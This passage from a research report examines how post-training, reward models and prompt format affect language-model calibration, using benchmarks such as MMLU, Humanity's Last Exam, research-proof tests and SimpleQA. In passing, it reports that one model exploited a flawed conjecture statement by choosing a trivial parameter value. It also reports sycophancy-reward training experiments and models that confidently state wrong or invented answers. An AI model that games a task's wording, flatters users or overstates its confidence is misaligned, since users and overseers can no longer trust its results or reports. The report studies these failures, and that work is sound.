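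Earlier comparisons had changed the model's training and its prompt format together. A post-trained model normally receives questions in a chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the model's own. To separate the effects of training and format, the team tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt that the base model received and once in the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained, plain prompt | Calibration error, post-trained, chat |
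|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, post-training added 0.131 to the calibration error and the chat format added another 0.027, so the format explains only a small part of the increase.

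Some of these models are close to being certain of everything. Gemma 3 4B gets 41.9% of the questions wrong in the chat format, and a model that put 100% on each of its chosen answers would have a calibration error of 0.419. The measured error is 0.421. (The paper describes counting all four options, but by that count a model that was always certain would score only half its error rate, about 0.21. The published numbers look more like errors on the chosen answer alone, in which case they are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.074.)

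The comparison also does not isolate the effect of preference training. Post-training can include other steps, such as imitation of example replies and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and this reinforcement learning may itself cause overconfidence.

### Rewards sharpen the distribution over answers

One explanation follows from the difference between predicting text and earning a reward. Suppose that a model is choosing between two answers, and that on questions of this kind the first is right 70% of the time. Let *q* be the probability the model gives to the first answer. Next-token training produces the lowest average loss at *q* = 0.7. If training instead pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

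0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

which is highest at *q* = 1. The model earns most by always giving the likelier answer. That is a reasonable policy for answering questions, but the probability no longer shows that the answer is wrong 30% of the time.

Developers usually restrain this by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *p* be the starting probability, which we assume is calibrated, and β the weight of the penalty. The best *q* then satisfies

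ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + (2*p* − 1) / β

With β at 0.2, answer probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90% rise to 80%, 95% and 99.8%. They are still in the right order, but all of them are now too high. Real preference training bases its reward on human judgments rather than an answer key, so it raises the probability of the answer people tend to like, whether or not it is right.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues more generally that base training and imitation of example replies promote calibration because both maximize the likelihood of given text. It argues that direct preference optimization and the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO degrade calibration because they favor whatever earns more reward. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to what they call preference collapse, in which a model trained on human preferences neglects alternative answers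 that may be correct.

The Mistral 7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this account, since the model stayed well calibrated after imitation training and became much less so after preference optimization. But the evidence on imitation training conflicts. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions from examples, and synthetic data were main causes of miscalibration. Both results could be right if the effect of imitation training depends on the examples, though neither result establishes this. A model that imitates confident replies written by a more knowledgeable model may learn to assert things it does not know, even though the training method rewards honest probabilities.

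Training with rewards does not always measurably worsen calibration either. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user. After two passes of GRPO, its calibration error was only 0.006 higher than the base model's, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The experiment therefore gives little support so far for the collapse in the paper's title. The training may have been too short or the reward too weak, and the paper proposes longer training as the next step.

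### Reward models prefer confident wording

Sharpening changes a model's probabilities, but a different mechanism could affect what the model writes about its own confidence. In the usual form of preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that sound sure, the chat model will learn to sound sure.

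In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this bias in reward models, which gave better scores to replies with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. Models also stated higher confidence after RLHF than before. The researchers used PPO to further train versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had only learned from example replies. Two of the resulting versions were trained with prompts that asked for a confidence score, one with the ordinary reward model and the other with a reward model corrected for the bias. Comparing the two separates the effect of asking for confidence from the effect of rewarding it.

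This is direct evidence of a cause, at least in models of this size, but it explains the GPT-4 charts less well. Those charts show the probabilities of four answer letters, and rewarding a model for writing "I am certain" would not obviously lead it to put 99% on B. Sharpening is the more plausible explanation for the charts. The reward model's bias probably matters more for someone using a chat window, who sees only the words.

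### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen.

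Confidence was measured in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven labels from "very low" to "very high". Confidence and calibration error were both higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Measure of confidence | Confidence, average of six open models | Calibration error, average of six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | Calibration error, GPT-5.2 |
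|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Label | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

The effect varied a lot between models. Confidence stated as a percentage rose by 0.354 in Qwen3 30B but by only 0.015 in Llama 3.1 70B. The direction was the same on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, although some of the differences there were negligible.

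Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a model that deferred to users would be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it must have had good reason to give it. Some of the difference in stated percentages may instead come from the wording of that prompt, which changed too, from "your answer" to "the answer".

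They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This takes no extra work and does reduce calibration error, but the test favored it because three of every four proposed answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The models' confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the models' own and still 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The team also saw no clear separation between the confidence given to right and to wrong answers. The recommendation therefore seems to correct the scale of the confidences more than it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and an operator with graded questions could correct the scale directly.

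This bias also cannot explain the damage to letter probabilities in the plain prompt, which has no model turn. When the team compared base and post-trained models using P(True), the chat format even lowered calibration error for three of the six post-trained models.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Confidence measured with a single prompt can also be misleading if the answer depends on the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who was the British prime minister after Arthur Balfour, which one could also phrase as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Suppose a model gives one name 95% of the time with the first wording and 5% of the time with the second. Either wording alone makes the model look nearly certain about that name, for or against, but across both it gives the name half the time.

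Cox and colleagues split a model's uncertainty into variation between wordings of a question and variation within each wording. In the example, a reply scores 1 if it gives the name and 0 if it does not. The variance over all replies is 0.25, of which 0.2025 (81%) comes from the change of wording and 0.0475 from variation within each wording. The share due to wording would be near zero for a model that responded only to the question's meaning. For real replies, Cox and colleagues represent each reply as a point in a space of meanings and split the spread of the points in the same way.

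In a comparison of Llama 2 models, the chat versions were more sensitive to rewording than the base versions. Post-training could therefore make a model's answers to one prompt more uniform without making them more consistent when the question is reworded. But the comparison covers only one model family from 2023, and it does not show that this sensitivity caused GPT-4's miscalibration.

The team also tested a remedy on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Six replies per question predicted errors better when each answered a different wording of the question than when all six answered the same wording, and accuracy did not fall. The team calls this better calibration but measures it with AUROC, which this report treats as a measure of discrimination.

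### Lost, or only badly expressed?

If preference training only distorted the scale of a model's confidence, a simple correction should fix it, but no correction could recover information about which answers are wrong if training had destroyed it.

Kadavath and colleagues tried such a correction in 2022 on a preference-trained version of their own model. Its probabilities for lettered options looked badly miscalibrated, as GPT-4's later did. They applied temperature scaling, which made extreme probabilities more moderate, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored calibration on several question sets.

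A temperature can only stretch or compress the scale, without using the questions or changing which option ranks first, so the model's probabilities must still have held most of the relevant information. The sharpening formula shows why one number can nearly undo the effect. It turned 60%, 70% and 90% into 80%, 95% and 99.8%, and a temperature of 3.2 turns these back into 61%, 71% and 87%. The match is worse at the top because the reward moved the highest probabilities by a somewhat different factor.

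Corrections have also worked on a later commercial model. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's calibration error on new questions was at most 0.048 on every benchmark tested. Rejecting questions below a chosen corrected confidence also brought the error rate down to approximately the intended level, which is possible only if low confidence goes with wrong answers. Low calibration error alone would not show that this information had survived, since a constant confidence can achieve it too. The correction cannot distinguish between answers that all have a raw confidence of exactly 1.0.

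*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* concludes, more pessimistically, that rescaling cannot fully undo the harm rewards do to calibration. A correction with more adjustable numbers than a single temperature reduced calibration error by 40% to 64% in all the models tested, but left the sycophancy-trained model at 0.042 and the comparison model at 0.037. That gap of 0.005 is weak evidence for the conclusion, since the harm itself was not statistically significant.

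*Know When You're Wrong* reports that a further round of training on examples after reinforcement learning restored calibration on seven benchmark tasks. This is useful to developers, but it is weaker evidence about what the model had retained after reinforcement learning, because the extra training could have taught the model its limits again.

### Asking the model instead

Users of commercial models often have no token probabilities to correct, so they have to rely on the confidence a model states in its reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that for preference-trained models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the science questions of SciQ. The calibration error was often about half as large. If a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its probabilities,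 preference training cannot have removed all of the model's information about when it is likely to be wrong.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models' stated confidence is mostly too high, possibly because models imitate how people express confidence. This is compatible with the finding of Tian and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with how often the answers were right. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its token probabilities average 95% while its stated confidence averages 85%, its stated confidence is closer to its accuracy but still too high.

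The newer open models fit the second finding better than the first. In the chat format, the six post-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had an average calibration error of 0.61 for stated percentages, 0.50 for labels, 0.29 for P(True) and 0.22 for letter probabilities. This is not a fair test of Tian and colleagues' finding, because the models had to rate all four options, not just the answer they would have given. A model that says "90%" to every option has an error of 0.65 on this test, even if it would do reasonably well when asked only about its preferred answer. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that stated confidence is the better measure in newer models. In Kumaran's experiments, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

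### No before-and-after figures for current models

OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 in 2023, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine later model reports they reviewed. Those reports covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The reviewers describe the GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow.

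When a developer publishes a model's base version, outsiders can compare calibration before and after post-training, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Only the developer can make this comparison for a commercial model without a public base version. The GPT-5.2 experiment, for example, compares two ways of presenting an answer to the finished model, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the model was before post-training.

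## Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam and on research mathematics

Leading models now answer over 90% of MMLU questions correctly, which leaves few wrong answers on which to check their confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a much harder benchmark and reported a calibration figure beside each accuracy score. The exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

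### How the exam measures confidence

The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the stated confidence. Phan and colleagues then calculate the root-mean-square form of calibration error:

RMS error = √( Σ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − confₘ)² )

They multiply the result by 100, so an error of 0.89 appears as 89. If a reply contains no confidence, the grading model records 100%. A model that wrote "I don't know" without a number would therefore be scored as wrong with 100% confidence.

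The launch results from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error, for a reason explained below.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
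| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 82 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 93 |

These models were nearly always wrong and usually stated high confidence. But the way Phan and colleagues chose the questions could exaggerate the models' overconfidence. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models had all failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one had succeeded. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On a benchmark made up of the 200 questions it got wrong, it would have 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 80 percentage points.

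The screening used four of the models in the table (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1). Their calibration errors average 86, compared with about 81 for the other four. Removing the questions a model answered correctly therefore explains little of its calibration error. But the screening probably affected the other four models too, because models tend to fail on the same questions.

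### What a constant confidence would look like

A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 80 points if it gets 10% of questions right and 30 points if it gets 60% right, though it is no better at noticing its mistakes in the second case. When a model is overconfident and always states the same confidence, its accuracy and calibration error add up to that confidence. So if calibration error falls only because accuracy rises, the sum should stay about the same.

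When Humanity's Last Exam launched, accuracy and calibration error added up to between 88 and 93 points for seven of the eight models tested, even though their accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%. The total for the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, was 82.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) gives figures for seven later models. It uses only HLE's text questions, first with the original wording and answers and then with the paper's corrections. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

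| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Sum, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected | Sum, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 96 | 48.2% | 49 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 79 | 46.8% | 32 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 78 | 43.3% | 36 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 85 | 38.8% | 46 | 85 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 66 | 96 | 38.2% | 57 | 95 |
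| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 81 | 36.4% | 46 | 82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73 | 93 | 29.0% | 63 | 92 |

Gemini 3 Pro fits the constant-confidence account. Its accuracy on the original questions was 27 points higher than that of o3-mini a year earlier, and its calibration error was 24 points lower, so higher accuracy can explain the whole improvement in calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 does not fit, because its calibration error was 40 points lower than o3-mini's while its accuracy was only 26 points higher.

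Average confidence also cannot exceed this sum, because the RMS error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 therefore averaged at most about 79% confidence on the original questions. That limit is still roughly twice their accuracy, but it suggests that they gave lower confidence than most of the launch models.

Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking both answered 30.0% of the original questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 55 and 66 respectively, so Qwen's stated confidence was further from its actual accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 both had a calibration error of 56 even though Gemini was more accurate, because Gemini was also more confident.

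When two models are equally accurate, the one with the lower calibration error may still be worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, two hypothetical models might each get half the questions right. The first always gives 80% confidence, so its calibration error is 30 points. The second gives 100% confidence on half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% on the other half, of which 20% are right. Its confidence is therefore 20 points too high on the first half and 40 on the second, for an RMS calibration error of about 32 points. But its AUROC is 0.80, while the first model's is 0.50. HLE's two published scores, accuracy and calibration error, would favour the first model even though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

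High stated confidence is usually closer to a model's actual accuracy on an easy test. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a chart-reading quiz with 102 scored items, made from 34 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% confidence and got 97% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 also got 97% right but was underconfident, averaging 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% confidence but got only 84% right. The quiz is small and comes from a single author at a company, but it illustrates how a model can look well calibrated simply because the questions are easy enough for its accuracy to match its usual confidence.

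### Wrong answers in the key

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with 90% confidence counts as confidently mistaken. HLE is particularly prone to this problem because its reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The screening also favoured questions with wrong keys, since even a model that knows the right answer is marked wrong on them.

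Phan and colleagues estimate from audits that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public questions or answers. They found about 18% disagreement in a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions. Skarlinski and colleagues, at the research organisation FutureHouse, had estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. Phan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the number of reviewers. Their figure would rise from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Experts can disagree with a correct answer, so none of these figures is a direct count of errors.

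Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 (in some cases only the worked solution) and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

On the full set of text questions, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 after the corrections. On the subset where the corrections changed the problem or the answer, its error fell 29 points, from 74 to 45, while its accuracy rose 30 points, from 19.0% to 48.9%. This is again almost exactly what would happen if the model's stated confidence had stayed constant. GPT-5.2's error on the same subset fell from 63 to 28, while its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

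For some questions, Zhai and colleagues changed only the answer key. The questions themselves stayed the same, so the lower calibration error on them reflects better measurement of the same behaviour. Across the full set, the corrections reduced each model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points, leaving it between 32 and 63, so faulty questions account for only a small part of the overconfidence.

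The corrections may also have gone too far in some cases. The team used model answers as evidence when looking for faulty questions and proposing repairs. If an answer key were changed to match the answer models usually give, their measured accuracy would rise and their calibration error would fall, even if the new answer were wrong. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The team also includes developers of Qwen, one of the tested models, though Qwen did not gain unusually much from the corrections.

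### Does calibration error measure hallucination?

Phan and colleagues describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, in which a model makes up false answers and presents them as fact. Kalai and colleagues object in their 2025 preprint that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination, and give two extreme examples. A model that always answers wrongly but states 0% confidence has zero calibration error, even though it hallucinates every time. If the model instead always answers correctly and still states 0% confidence, it never hallucinates, but its calibration error is 100%.

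The objection is sound as a matter of definition. Calibration error measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, not whether it should have answered. Kalai and colleagues note that withholding a doubtful answer may be better than labelling it as uncertain, because some users disregard the label. HLE gives no credit for withholding an answer. Tests that deduct points for wrong answers, such as the versions of SimpleQA with a stated error penalty, more directly measure whether a model withholds answers when it should.

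GPT-4o, one of HLE's launch models, got 97.3% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 89. Underconfidence could not have produced an error that large, because the model had too few right answers to be underconfident about. It must therefore have been highly confident in wrong answers, which is close to what Phan and colleagues meant. This inference becomes weaker as accuracy rises. For a model that gets 60% right, an error of 40 could mean that it always says 100% or that it always says 20%, because the metric squares the difference between confidence and accuracy, which removes the sign.

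Calibration error still measures whether users can take a model's stated confidence literally, which matters to anyone who skips checking an answer because that confidence is high.

### Predicting success on open conjectures

On HLE, a model states its confidence once it has an answer. A mathematician choosing a research problem needs an estimate before anyone has spent weeks on it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested such estimates on open problems, which have no published solution for a model to recall.

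In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model was to list only conjectures it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and it gave a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with access to the literature and computing tools. A separate copy checked every claimed solution, and the team had the results formalized in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically.

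Thirteen of the conjectures did not belong in the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, including two that the model had solved while preparing the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. The team's wording of the other two left out a condition, and the model had exploited the omission, for example by using a parameter value that made an equation trivially true.

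Of the remaining 87, the model solved 9, or 10.3%. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. For example, it stated 85% confidence on a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, but only reduced the conjecture to two conditions that it could not establish.

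Yet the model's AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Such a ranking can be useful even though every stated probability is too high. The 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or more included 4 of the 9 solved ones. A mathematician who had time for only 17 problems and chose them at random would have expected fewer than 2 solved ones.

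A forecaster who knew the overall success rate and gave 10.3% for every problem would have had a Brier score of 0.093, compared with the actual 0.351. Replacing each stated probability with the success rate in its row of the table would give about 0.083, though this figure is optimistic because those rates are calculated from the same outcomes used for scoring. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that success is rare, rather than from ranking the problems. The ranking matters more to someone deciding which problem to try first.

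The way the model chose problems probably made it look more overconfident than it is. A model might consider 1,000 open problems, each with a 10% chance of success, and give estimates that scatter around 10%. If it lists only the problems that it rates at 50% or more, every estimate on the list is too high. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on lower ratings. The restriction may also have made the ranking look worse, because it excluded famous problems that the model would have rated as nearly hopeless.

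The evidence for the ranking is thin. Five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument, one of which settled two related problems and the other three. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such groups, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They also do not specify how much effort went into each problem. If the campaign worked harder on the conjectures that the model had rated highly, that extra effort could explain part of the ratings' apparent accuracy.

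### Confidence in research proofs

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, tested confidence on a larger set of research problems, which the models did not choose. They took 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at two theoretical computer science conferences, STOC and COLT, in 2026. Each model had to prove each theorem in ordinary mathematical prose, with access to earlier work cited in the paper but not to the paper itself. It stated its confidence while producing the proof. A proof passed if at least two of three separate GPT-5.5 runs accepted it.

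| Model and reasoning effort | Proofs accepted | RMS calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 18.1% | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 17.3 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.3% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7 | 3.7 |
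| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 1.8% | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had by far the lowest calibration errors but also by far the fewest accepted proofs. Yang and colleagues warn that it may have given nearly every proof a confidence close to its low success rate, without being able to identify the few good ones. This would be the constant-confidence problem again, with a constant near zero that makes the model look very well calibrated.

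Chance alone would produce errors of this size, because the calculation puts about 40 proofs in each confidence group and acceptance rates vary between groups that small. A model that stated its overall acceptance rate as its confidence in every proof would still have an RMS error of about 2 points if that rate were 2%, and about 6 points if it were 15.6%. The results for Opus 4.8, and the 4.3-point error for GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, are therefore no better than a constant forecast could achieve.

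The sums show that average confidence was at most about 30% for every GPT configuration and about 4% for Opus 4.8, so the models in the table do not report 90% confidence regardless of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98% on Sánchez's chart quiz, so it depends strongly on how hard the task is. A user could rely on that difference to decide which kinds of work to give the model, even if its confidence could not be used to tell good proofs from bad ones within a single kind.

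GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence was also much smaller here than on the open conjectures, where the gap was 51 points. The two studies used different configurations and prompts, and the conjecture study excluded any estimate below 50%. Timing may also matter, because writing out a proof can expose a step the model cannot justify, and the model made its conjecture forecasts before any attempt.

The labels depend on an automatic judge. One author read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, which is some evidence that the judge's acceptances are reliable, but did not check how often it rejected valid proofs. Each wrongful rejection would make a confident model look worse calibrated than it is, as a wrong answer key does on HLE.

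Yang and colleagues also tried a proof system in which GPT-5.5 estimated how solvable each part of a problem was and worked first on the more promising parts. Over five runs it proved 96 of the 398 theorems, compared with 93 for a simpler system that broke the problem into parts without this search. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same proofs, the count was 84 for the search system and 96 for the simpler one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may not have been calibrated well enough to guide the search. Poor discrimination seems at least as likely a cause, since choosing which part to try next depends mostly on ranking the parts correctly.

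## SimpleQA with and without a stated penalty for errors

Humanity's Last Exam scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer. SimpleQA grades each reply as right, wrong or not attempted, so its results also show how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI released it in 2024 with 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president.

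In the version of their work published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They gave both models the questions alone, and then the same questions with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
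| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the questions, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often.

These figures also give a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to skip. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given voluntarily. If the instruction left its voluntary answers about the same, its decisions to answer or abstain had an AUROC of about 0.73. It still answered too often for a test with a penalty of 1, since more than half of its voluntary answers were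 wrong.

### Why a calibrated base model still states falsehoods

In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues begin by explaining why a base model would invent facts even if its training text contained no errors. For example, they asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

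The argument compares two tasks, producing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. The judging test consists half of valid answers and half of randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test if we count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cutoff of 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that

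error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at the cutoff. Some text gets a probability above 1/E from the model, and δ is the difference between that text's share of the training text and its share of the model's own output. Generating is therefore at least as hard as judging, and when V/E and δ are small, the error rate for generating is at least about twice the error rate for judging.

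The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model generates that falsehood with probability above 1/E. The same falsehood has a weight of only 1/(2E) in the judging test, which gives the factor of 2. If the judge rejects a true answer, the model has given that answer too little probability. A calibrated model must still put as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. The few valid answers below the cutoff can hold very little of that probability, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

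Birthdays are a hard case because nothing else about a person reveals the date. A model that has never seen someone's birthday cannot judge whether a proposed date is right, so it cannot reliably generate the right one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face such questions with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of later birthday questions will concern facts that were not in the data. This estimate does not depend on the model forgetting facts it has read only once.

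A calibrated base model should then be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts both 2/364 (the value for birthdays) and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that figure, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The paper's supplement constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so no proof could raise the bound much under the same assumptions.

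Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the floor on errors. When asked for an unfamiliar birthday, the constructed model abstains as often as "I don't know" follows that question in the text, and otherwise picks a date at random. It has learned how often people abstain, but not to abstain whenever it lacks the answer. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it no longer imitates its training text. Hallucination is therefore avoidable, as Kalai and colleagues emphasize, but after the base stage a model still has to learn when to abstain.

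They add that a finished model *should* be poorly calibrated in the sense of δ. A model that replaces its guesses with "I don't know" departs from its training text, but its confidence can still match how often it is right. Poor calibration in the sense of δ is therefore not a reason to accept the overconfidence that OpenAI found in GPT-4 after post-training.

The floor applies to arbitrary facts and to questions that resemble the training data, but it does not explain every invented fact. Models have often invented references, for example, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the predicted link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear once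 in training.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage abstaining because they measure only accuracy, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

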